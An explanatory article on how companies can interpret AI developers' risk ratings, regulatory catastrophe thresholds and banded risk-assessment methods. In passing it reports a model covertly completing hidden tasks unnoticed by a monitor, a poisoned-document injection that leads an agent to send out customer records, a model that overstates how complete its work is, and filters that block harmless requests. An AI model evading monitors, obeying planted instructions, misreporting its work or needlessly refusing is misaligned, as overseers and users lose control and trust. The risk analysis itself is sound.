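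A higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Biology experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, and none rated it as highly as a world-leading specialist. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2 but added extra safeguards anyway. An outsider therefore can't infer a model's level from its safeguards.

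### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

Misalignment is harder to test than knowledge of virology, and Anthropic gives the overall risk in words. The words changed several times during 2026.

| Month | Models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Those in the February Risk Report | Very low |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Mythos 5 | Very low |
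| August | Those in the August Risk Report, including Mythos 5 | Low |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The April wording comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). For the June entry, the summary of Mythos 5's system card originally gave the risk as "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on June 25 to match the main text. A customer who copied the summary before then had the wrong rating until August, when the rating changed to "low".

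Anthropic explained that it had become less certain because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. This is a reasonable way to treat uncertainty, but Mythos 5 itself had not changed between June and August, so the insurer's claims agent would have made no more mistakes in August than in June.

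Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Multiplying these ratings as if they were probabilities can give answers that differ by a factor of eight, depending on which fair reading of the words one uses. If "very unlikely" means a 5% chance of hidden misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would contain it, the chance of uncontained hidden misalignment is 5% × 40%, or 2%. If the words mean 1% and 75%, the chance is 1% × 25%, or 0.25%.

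Each new system card updates the August argument. For Mythos 5.1, the claim about covert action needed the most attention. LinuxArena tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitoring system noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, but against the weaker monitor that Anthropic used in the spring. Anthropic concluded that the claim was about as strong as before, because the new model was somewhat stealthier but the monitor was also better, and kept the rating at "low".

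The November rating for Mythos 5.2 was another update of the same argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, tentatively agreed with it. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) also described the ratings as "ultimately a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. He thinks the judgement is usually good.

Outside evaluators have checked parts of Anthropic's work. Before the November release, METR (2026) tested whether Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research and thought it unlikely that the model could do so fully. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. The test gives little direct support to the "low" rating for misalignment, which is a different risk. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued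 that the risk from automated research was "very low", and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, though the risk could still have been very low.

The rating commits Anthropic to less than a customer might expect. Anthropic has promised to keep testing its models against its thresholds and publish the results, but it went ahead with its next release 18 days after it published the higher rating in August. The policy also leaves Anthropic considerable discretion, since an April clarification confirms that the company may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. An insurer that wants commitments such as notice before a model changes or compensation for a fault has to get them into the contract.

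### What the insurer would be copying

Anthropic's misalignment rating covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could act covertly in ways that make a later global catastrophe more likely. The insurer is worried about a claims agent that accepts forged invoices. If the agent paid out $30 million on them, the insurer's finances would suffer badly that year, but Anthropic would have no reason to change the rating.

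The less alarming findings in the same system card are more useful to the insurer. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often states guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and exaggerates how complete its work is. The model also resisted hidden instructions better than any earlier Claude model on an outside benchmark. These findings affect how many claims a person should review, although the insurer would still have to test the agent on its own claims.

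The rated model may not be the one the insurer uses. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Such safeguards can inconvenience ordinary customers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. Filters that lower Anthropic's risk therefore add to the risk of a company whose work depends on those requests.

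Anthropic also uses "low" both for risk before controls and for risk after them. It rates the chemical and biological risk as low because of its safeguards, which makes this a residual risk. It rates the risk from automated research as low mainly because the model isn't good enough to replace Anthropic's researchers, which is closer to an inherent risk. In a risk register with separate columns for the two, the first rating would go under residual risk and the second under inherent risk.

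How reliable a residual rating is depends on the controls behind it, which a customer can't inspect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap disclosed in the August Risk Report. Anthropic first released models with the filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on the contractor chats until April 2026.

The labels are even harder to compare between developers. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do before safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after them, so the same model could receive both labels. A risk manager who put both in one column would rank OpenAI's model as more dangerous, but the labels alone don't justify that ranking.

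A low tier can also hide a large change in capability. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers for cyber risk because the model cannot yet carry out complete operations by itself with new methods of attack. In one test, the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5, though the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. For a company that is slow to install security updates, this result is more relevant than the tier.

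Anthropic also gives no probability for "low." On a five-point scale like the retailer's, somebody would probably enter it as a 2, which stands for a 1% to 5% chance per year. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is about 18%. Anthropic would presumably not want such a figure in a customer's risk register.

Anthropic's rating has no time horizon either. It describes the company's models and safeguards on a particular date, so it doesn't estimate the risk over a period such as a ten-year lease. The report published on August 14 covered the situation on July 15. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that a month's delay would once have seemed fine but now seems long.

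The landlord could reuse almost nothing from the AI developers' frameworks, which mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual fall in tenants' demand for office space would not meet that criterion, however much money the landlord lost.

Still, the levels can affect a customer indirectly. If OpenAI delays a model because of its cyber capabilities, a company that has planned a product around that model has a supplier problem. The insurer could record this as a delay of, say, three months and estimate its cost without needing to know how likely the model was to cause a catastrophe.

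### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to ordinary risk management. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable models, which it classifies as posing "systemic risk", and developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply. The code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

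For each of the four, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The signatory may add other measures, including risk estimates. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method works.

The decision must include a safety margin because tests may miss some of a model's abilities, the model may improve after testing, and safeguards may work less well than expected. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must act, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. This gives the tiers a time horizon for the arrival of an ability, but not for any harm.

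The code calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, which a risk register needs. Developers may express these estimates as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. One of the code's examples is a matrix that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, so a developer can comply without giving any numbers. Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary.

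The code lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can challenge the reasoning. Like the Delphi figures, the estimates concern harm to society, not the insurer's own financial losses.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The terms at the top of these scales vary as much as the lower labels. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the number of people killed or seriously injured. New York's legislature passed a higher figure in its RAISE Act in 2025, but later amendments brought the act into line with California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Among developers, OpenAI and xAI also give figures, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes in full.

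| Source | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | One incident, with a listed cause such as help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or escape from control |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Weapons, or conduct by the AI that would be a crime if a person did it |
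| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Much as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Large-scale harm from the most capable models |
| Delphi study, level 5 | More than 1 million killed | $100 billion or more | Harm over five years; also counts damage to democracy and other intangible harm |
| OpenAI ("severe harm") | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Only in the categories OpenAI tracks |
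| xAI (misuse) | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Given as an example; its 2026 weapons thresholds refer to catastrophic damage without a figure |
| Google DeepMind ("severe harm") | No figure | No figure | "Heightened risk of severe harm" |

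Suppose an AI agent with no meaningful human oversight carries out a cyberattack that shuts down a region's hospitals, killing seventy patients and causing $600 million in property damage. This would be catastrophic under California's law and New York's amended law, but not under the version New York's legislature passed in 2025. It falls below both of xAI's thresholds and far below OpenAI's. On the Delphi scale, the deaths are "substantial", the middle of five levels, and the property damage is "severe", one level higher.

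Each of these thresholds is reasonable for its purpose. A legislature that wants early reports of trouble has good reason to set a low bar. The Delphi researchers needed a scale that went up to human extinction, and a developer deciding when to stop work on a model may want to reserve its strictest rule for enormous harm. But "catastrophic" in a risk register could mean 51 deaths or a million unless the entry names its source.

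The definitions also leave out losses that could ruin a company. California counts property damage from a single incident, so the hospitals' lost income might not count, and neither would a price war that bankrupted half the insurance industry. The laws do create a direct risk for large developers, which SB 53 defines as those earning more than $500 million a year. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. That is small relative to their revenue, but they should list it as an ordinary legal risk.

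### How much risk would be acceptable?

A risk tolerance needs both a severity and a probability, and a definition of catastrophe gives only the severity. OpenAI has decided that thousands of deaths would be severe harm, but not what probability of such harm is too high. Its definition is compatible with tolerating a one-in-a-hundred chance of an event that kills 5,000 people, which means 50 expected deaths, or only a one-in-a-million chance, which means 0.005.

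Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, graded the frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No developer expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or documented how it had chosen that tolerance.

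Meta ranked first even though it gives no figures, because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. The graders gave substantial credit for clear written descriptions, so missing numbers don't fully explain the low scores.

The grades have limits. They measure only what developers have written down, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. The graders assessed Anthropic's policy from before its February 2026 rewrite. The graders also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. Their benchmark is deliberately demanding. A framework that combined the best score any developer got on each criterion would get 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas graded, perhaps because developers are less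 able to do this part well.

Some frameworks also measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. This makes some sense for Anthropic, but the insurer can be attacked with anybody's model, so it needs to know the total risk, which the rival's release has increased.

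Experts surveyed in autumn 2024 generally wanted several parties, rather than developers alone, to set risk thresholds, and wanted outsiders to be able to verify them. The results appear in Schuett, Choi and colleagues' *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, for which 166 of 379 invited experts responded to 98 statements. The experts warned of conflicts of interest and thought that companies might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues did not ask directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that they were.

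Advocates of numerical limits often point to aviation. Under the guidance for large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these accidents to the aircraft's own systems, which gave one in ten million, and divided that by an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft. At that limit, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year can expect each of these failures about once a century.

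AI has no equivalent for most of this calculation. There is no record of catastrophes to start from, and nobody has a list of the ways in which a model could cause one. It is also unclear what unit should replace the flight hour. The one-in-a-billion limit per flight hour makes flying very safe, but it would be far too lax if applied to each chatbot request, because a chatbot that handles a billion requests a day could then cause one catastrophe a day on average.

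Developers reply that the science does not yet support numerical limits, and their experience partly supports this. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to include a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective computing power. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out one of its research thresholds required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The experts in the survey also agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk are lacking.

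This is a good reason to distrust anyone who puts the risk from a model at 0.3%, but a weaker reason to have no stated tolerance. A tolerance is a decision about how much risk to run, and a company can make it before it can measure the risk well. A developer might answer that a limit nobody can check encourages convenient estimates, a worry the survey's experts shared. In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested a compromise in which a developer would use a limit on risk to help choose its capability thresholds, then base most decisions on those thresholds, which are easier to test.

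Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much a number can help. One sign Anthropic looks for is that AI has doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period. In April 2026 it had to clarify that this meant the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not its researchers' productivity. Anthropic's technical staff had estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated that the model sped up overall progress by a factor of less than two.

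In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objected strongly because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The number did not settle the dispute, but readers can see that the two sides disagree about whether progress has doubled and can look for evidence, which is much harder when the disagreement is about whether a risk is "low" or "very low".

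## How do severity and likelihood bands turn a scenario into a risk level?

The insurer would find "low" and "severe" easier to use if each word stood for a published range of numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment built such a scale for AI by adapting probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. In PRA's landmark study, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, analysts broke a complex failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*).

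Engineers know roughly how often a valve sticks, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates, so Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose a band instead of an exact figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) classes this approach as semi-quantitative, between verbal ratings like "low" and a full numerical model.

### From an aspect to a harm

An assessor first records the system and version being assessed, its safeguards, and a time frame such as one or five years. The assessor then works through about 60 "aspects" of the system in four categories: what it can do, what it knows, what its surroundings let it do (such as use tools or reach the internet), and the parts of life it could affect. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the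 wrong one.

For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that aspect were as strong as it could plausibly be while everything else stayed the same. The harm might come from the AI doing something too well, such as inventing a new scam, or too badly, such as misjudging how a power plant works. The assessor then writes out the steps that lead from the aspect to the harm, starting from either end. The landlord, for example, could start with mass unemployment among office staff and work backwards.

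The next step is to assign the scenario a severity level. The framework describes each level in several ways, including the numbers below and verbal descriptions of damage to politics, the environment and social order.

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | Out of work for a year or more | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1+ | $10 million+ | 300+ | A bad multi-car crash |
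| 2. Tragic | 20+ | $200 million+ | 6,000+ | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700+ | $7 billion+ | 200,000+ | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000+ | $40 billion+ | 12 million+ | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million+ | $35 trillion+ | 15,000+ | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million+ | $400 trillion+ | Most people cannot earn enough to live | A third world war |

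The death thresholds are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on) and don't come from data on AI. Each band is therefore wider than the one before, from a factor of 20 at level 1 to a factor of more than 140 at level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues wanted the scale to reflect how harm from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global one, but they picked the starting point of the sequence because it gave practical levels.

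The table's damage threshold for level 4 and unemployment threshold for level 5 look like misprints. At the first three levels, one death is equivalent to $10 million in damage or 300 people out of work for a year or more. At that rate, level 4 would begin at $400 billion and level 5 at about a billion people out of work. A $100 billion loss would then be "severe" instead of "devastating", as it is in the printed table. Level 6 also departs from the rate, presumably because its threshold would otherwise be $5,000 trillion, far more than the world's total wealth.

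### Reading off the level

The assessor also chooses a likelihood level for the scenario causing harm of that severity within the time frame. The workbook, a spreadsheet that guides the assessor, then looks up the risk level, from 0 to 9.

| Likelihood level | Chance | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Over 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
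| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | Under 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

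Unlike the retailer's matrix, this method does not multiply severity by likelihood. Severity counts for more than likelihood at the extremes. A globally catastrophic scenario stays at level 6 even if its probability is 1 in 50 million, while a harm of severity 1 never rises above level 4. The likelihood scale has a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so a probability of 1 in a billion, the aviation limit for each flight hour, has no level.

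The examples for the likelihood levels could mislead an assessor because many describe a single attempt, such as one hand of poker. Suppose a claims agent has a 1 in 2 million chance of a serious failure on each document and reads a million documents a year. The chance per document sounds like likelihood 2, but the chance of at least one serious failure in a year is about 39%, which is likelihood 8.

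### A poisoned document

One of the framework's examples suits the insurer well. An AI system consults a store of documents before it acts. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the system adds it to the store. Later, the system retrieves the document and follows the instructions, sending confidential data to an outsider. The relevant aspect is the system's ability to manage its own data, and the harm is to people's privacy and security.

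Wisakanto and colleagues trace this path but do not rate it, so all the figures below are illustrative. The insurer's claims agent accepts documents from customers, and the time frame is one year.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| An attacker submits a poisoned document | 50% |
| The agent stores it and later retrieves it | 40% |
| The hidden instructions get past the filters | 30% |
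| The agent sends out the records of two million customers | 20% |

Multiplying the four gives 1.2%, which is likelihood 7. If the breach costs $75 per customer, the total is $150 million, or severity 1. The risk level is 4. (The label for severity 1 is "marginal but non-trivial", which the insurer's finance chief might dispute.)

The insurer then logs its reasons, including where each estimate came from. The 30% might come from a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it), and the 50% might be a guess based on past fraud. The log should also give the assumptions, the likely biases and how much the answer would change if an assumption were wrong. If the insurer required a person to approve every outgoing file, and this cut the chance of the last step from 20% to 1%, the overall chance would fall to 0.06%, which is likelihood 5, and the risk level would drop from 4 to 2. Assessing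 the scenario without and with the approval step gives the insurer something like an inherent and a residual rating.

Deeper versions of the assessment also cover how a harm could spread. The framework lists 26 mechanisms, including correlation, where many users of similar systems suffer the same failure. If 30 insurers ran the same agent and the same trick worked on all of them, the damage would be $4.5 billion, which is severity 2. At the same likelihood, the risk level would be 5. The extra harm would fall on other insurers and their customers, so it belongs in a rating of harm to society, not in the insurer's own loss estimate.

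Once the assessor has gone through every aspect, the workbook produces three documents. A report card shows the highest risk level found in each of ten groups of aspects. A second matrix counts how many scenarios fell in each cell, and an output log records the scenarios and the reasoning behind them.

### Why use bands at all?

The insurer can't reliably tell a 1.2% chance from a 1.4% chance, and bands don't require it to. They can also reduce disputes between assessors. If one assessor thinks an attack is 50% likely and another thinks 90%, the overall chance is either 1.2% or about 2.2%. Both are likelihood 7, so the assessors can move on to the steps where a disagreement would matter.

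Bands also let an assessor combine kinds of evidence that aren't normally combined. A red team produces a success rate, a benchmark produces a score, and a specialist may offer only an argument that the system lacks some ability the attack requires. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest the assessor use each as evidence for a particular step. Turning an argument into a probability takes judgement, but "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" is easier to defend than 0.4%.

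They add that precision matters less when the stakes are enormous. A global catastrophe with a probability far below 1% can still have a large expected harm, so a rough estimate may be enough to show that it deserves attention. But a company choosing between two expensive safeguards needs to know more than that both risks deserve attention.

### What the bands hide

In the poisoned document example, a breach with a 1.1% chance of costing $11 million has an expected loss of $121,000. A breach with a 9% chance of costing $190 million has an expected loss of $17.1 million, about 140 times as much. Both have likelihood 7, severity 1 and risk level 4.

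Small changes in likelihood and severity near the edges of their bands can move a risk by two levels. A 0.9% chance of losing $190 million is level 3, while a 1.2% chance of losing $210 million is level 5, even though the expected loss rises by less than 50%, from $1.7 million to $2.5 million. An executive who doesn't want to own a level 5 risk could negotiate for slightly lower estimates.

The matrix can also put risks in the wrong order, as Cox found with ordinary matrices. A 12% chance of an accident that kills 25 people means three expected deaths and gets level 5. A 1 in 20,000 chance of one that kills two million people means 100 expected deaths and gets level 4.

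The top likelihood band, likelihood 8, runs from 10% to certainty, which is especially wide for a company's purposes. The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with pragmatic mitigations, and both figures fall in this band. A board that looked only at the level would conclude that the mitigations achieved nothing, although they cut the estimated chance nearly in half.

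Bands can make a large disagreement look small. After the 2022 forecasting tournament, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. At severity 6, these estimates give risk levels of 9 and 8. The sceptics would probably object to a scale on which a 167-fold difference in probability changes the risk level by only one point, although one could take the similar levels to mean that both groups should treat the risk as serious.

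### The highest reasonable estimate

When several people assess a system, each makes an independent estimate. If the estimates differ a lot, the assessors compare their reasoning and revise, much as in the Delphi method, but they don't have to agree. The team then uses the highest estimate that remains, because Wisakanto and colleagues want to avoid underestimating a risk. Similarly, the Australian government's *3. Inherent risk assessment* tells officials to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree.

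The rule suits a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument is stronger if even the most worried competent assessor finds the risk tolerable.

A risk register, by contrast, has to rank risks against each other. Suppose five assessors put the yearly chance of the $150 million breach at 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8% and 4%. The average is 1.16%, which gives an expected loss of $1.7 million, while the highest estimate gives $6 million. Suppose the same register also contains a fire with an undisputed 2% chance of costing $120 million, an expected loss of $2.4 million. The fire ranks above the breach if the insurer uses the average, but below it if the insurer uses the highest estimate. Using the highest estimate raises a risk most when assessors disagree about it, so it would push AI up a register full of better-understood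 risks. Some boards may want that, but they should know the rule has this effect.

Touzet and colleagues describe risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's levels of risk analysis. The lower levels identify a worst case and then a plausible upper bound. The higher levels produce best estimates, then a curve showing the chance of each size of loss, and finally a set of curves showing how much the experts disagree. The highest reasonable estimate is close to a plausible upper bound, whereas ranking by expected loss requires at least a best estimate.

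The rule can greatly overstate the risk if a team combines the highest severity and the highest likelihood from different assessments. Suppose one assessor expects frequent small harms (likelihood 8, severity 1) and another expects a very rare disaster (likelihood 4, severity 4). Each scenario has risk level 4. Combining the higher likelihood with the higher severity gives level 8, for a frequent disaster that neither assessor expects. The workbook lets a team avoid this by recording the two scenarios separately.

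### Converting to a five-point scale

A company that receives such an assessment will want to place it on its own scale. The illustrative conversion below is not part of the framework. It uses the retailer's impact ratings and those of an imaginary multinational whose money thresholds are 1,000 times higher, so its top rating begins at $10 billion. For severity 4, it uses $400 billion, the figure the framework's own rate implies.

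| Severity level | Damage | Retailer's impact rating | Multinational's impact rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million to $200 million | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | $200 million to $7 billion | 5 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | $7 billion to $400 billion | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| 4 | $400 billion to $35 trillion | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | $35 trillion to $400 trillion | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Over $400 trillion | 5 | 5 |

All six severity levels fall in the retailer's top severity band. Even the multinational's scale puts a $20 billion loss in the same band as the end of the world economy. Over one year, likelihood ratings of 6 and below all become a 1, the lowest rating on the retailer's scale, while a 7 could be a 2 or 3 and an 8 could be a 3, 4 or 5.

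A globally catastrophic scenario with a 1 in 200 chance would therefore score 5 × 1 = 5 on the retailer's matrix, the same as a $15 million loss with a 1 in 50 million chance. The framework puts the catastrophe at risk level 8 and the loss at 0. The Australian government's matrix for AI projects, in *3. Threshold assessment*, also loses detail at the top of its scale, rating both "major" and "severe" consequences "high" whether they are possible, likely or almost certain.

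The table converts only the size of a loss, so the company still has to decide whose loss to measure. If AI put 15 million office workers out of work for over a year, the severity would be 4, but the landlord in that scenario might lose $10 million, which is the bottom of severity 1. A company using the framework would do better to copy the severity and likelihood levels into separate columns for harm to society, then estimate its own loss from the scenario. It should not copy the risk level into its own score column, where an 8 out of 9 would look like an 8 out of 25 and fall within the retailer's tolerance.

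### One number for a whole system

Wisakanto and colleagues object to reducing an AI system's risk to one figure because that hides how different risks affect society and interact. Their method lets assessors link each scenario to breakdowns in social ties, the economy, infrastructure, government, the environment and public health, and the report card shows the results for each of these six kinds of breakdown.

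But the report card also shows the highest risk level in the assessment, and a busy board will probably remember that number. It is the same whether a system has one level 7 scenario or fifty. Assessing more scenarios can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a developer that searched harder could end up with a worse-looking system than a less thorough competitor. Each report carries a code for the depth of the assessment, which helps a careful reader avoid comparing maximums from assessments of different depths.

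### Has anyone tried it?

The framework is still at an early stage. According to PRA for AI, the project's website, the project released the workbook as an alpha (an early test version) in October 2024 and updated it in November. The 2025 paper describes it as being in its first user tests. The project expected to release another version in June 2025, with a more detailed list of hazards, and also planned a case study of a large AI model. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, which mentions the paper's release in April 2025, lists the November 2024 version as current.

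Wisakanto and colleagues report that specialists who reviewed early drafts liked how the framework breaks scenarios into steps and records uncertainty. The reviewers also asked for exercises to train assessors' judgement before they start. A full assessment takes a lot of time and expertise, and an outsider may not have enough access to a commercial model to do it well.

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues called the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is a co-author of their paper. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues also found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, and they chose two other proposals for their detailed comparison. Nobody outside the project appears to have published a test of whether two teams would give the same AI system the same risk levels. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the results may not be perfectly reproducible.

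## How does a probabilistic model turn AI test results into an expected loss?

The insurer can't work out how much money to set aside from a risk level between 0 and 9. SaferAI, which graded the developers' safety frameworks, wants to estimate losses in dollars from the kind of tests developers already run. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, argue that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and that developers tend to stop at the score. If an AI model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles, someone still has to estimate how many more companies criminals will rob and how much they will steal.

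SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, break each one into factors, and estimate those factors for a world without AI. Then they pick indicators of AI ability, ask experts how the factors would change as the indicators rise, and combine the answers in a simulation. For an attack, the factors multiply:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

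When a harm has no attacker, a single figure for how often the dangerous sequence begins replaces the first two factors.

### Counting ransomware gangs

The formula has had one large trial, in cybersecurity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Attackers, targets and types of attack can be combined in hundreds of ways, so the paper includes only combinations that were common in the past, realistic and likely to become worse with AI. The attacks range from amateurs sending fake invoices to governments stealing secrets.

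Their worked example is a gang of about ten people that breaks into firms with 75 to 250 employees, copies their files, locks the originals and hopes for a ransom of around $100,000. The retailer's payroll supplier could easily be such a firm. No public source counts these gangs, so the modellers estimated the number. They assumed that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from larger criminal operators, and that about 200 of them are gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs go after firms like these (80 gangs), that 40% of the 80 both steal and lock files (32 gangs), and that 29% of the 32 break in by the route in the scenario, which leaves about 10. Some of these percentages come from industry surveys, and others are guesses that the modellers label as guesses. They put the 5th percentile at 1 gang and the 95th at 40.

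They estimated the number of attempts per gang per year in three ways. A gang's working hours would allow about 150. Dividing known successes per criminal by an assumed success rate of 10% suggested 350, and the number of paydays a gang needs to keep its members motivated suggested 400. They chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

At the most likely values, 10 gangs together make 2,000 attempts a year and succeed 200 times. If each success did $500,000 of damage, an illustrative figure, the expected loss would be $100 million a year.

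This understates the average because the ranges are lopsided. There could be 30 more gangs than the best guess, but at most 10 fewer. The modellers fit a curve to each range, and for quantities like these the curve's mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If we treat 1 and 40 as the extremes for simplicity, the mean is 13.5 gangs. The same shortcut gives about 229 attempts per gang. The gangs would then succeed about 310 times a year instead of 200, even though the best guesses haven't changed.

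The success rate is calculated from a chain of steps, which engineers have two standard ways of drawing. An event tree starts with the first event and branches forward into its possible consequences, while a fault tree starts with the harm and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. SaferAI's approach is closer to a fault tree. The probabilities multiply along the chain, as they did for the poisoned document, so five steps with a 63% chance each give about 10%. If the attacker can try two routes and needs only one to work, the chance of success is one minus the chance that both fail. Two independent routes at 40% give 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. Murray and colleagues take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' actions sorted into 14 kinds of objective, and keep only the steps whose failure would make the attack fail.

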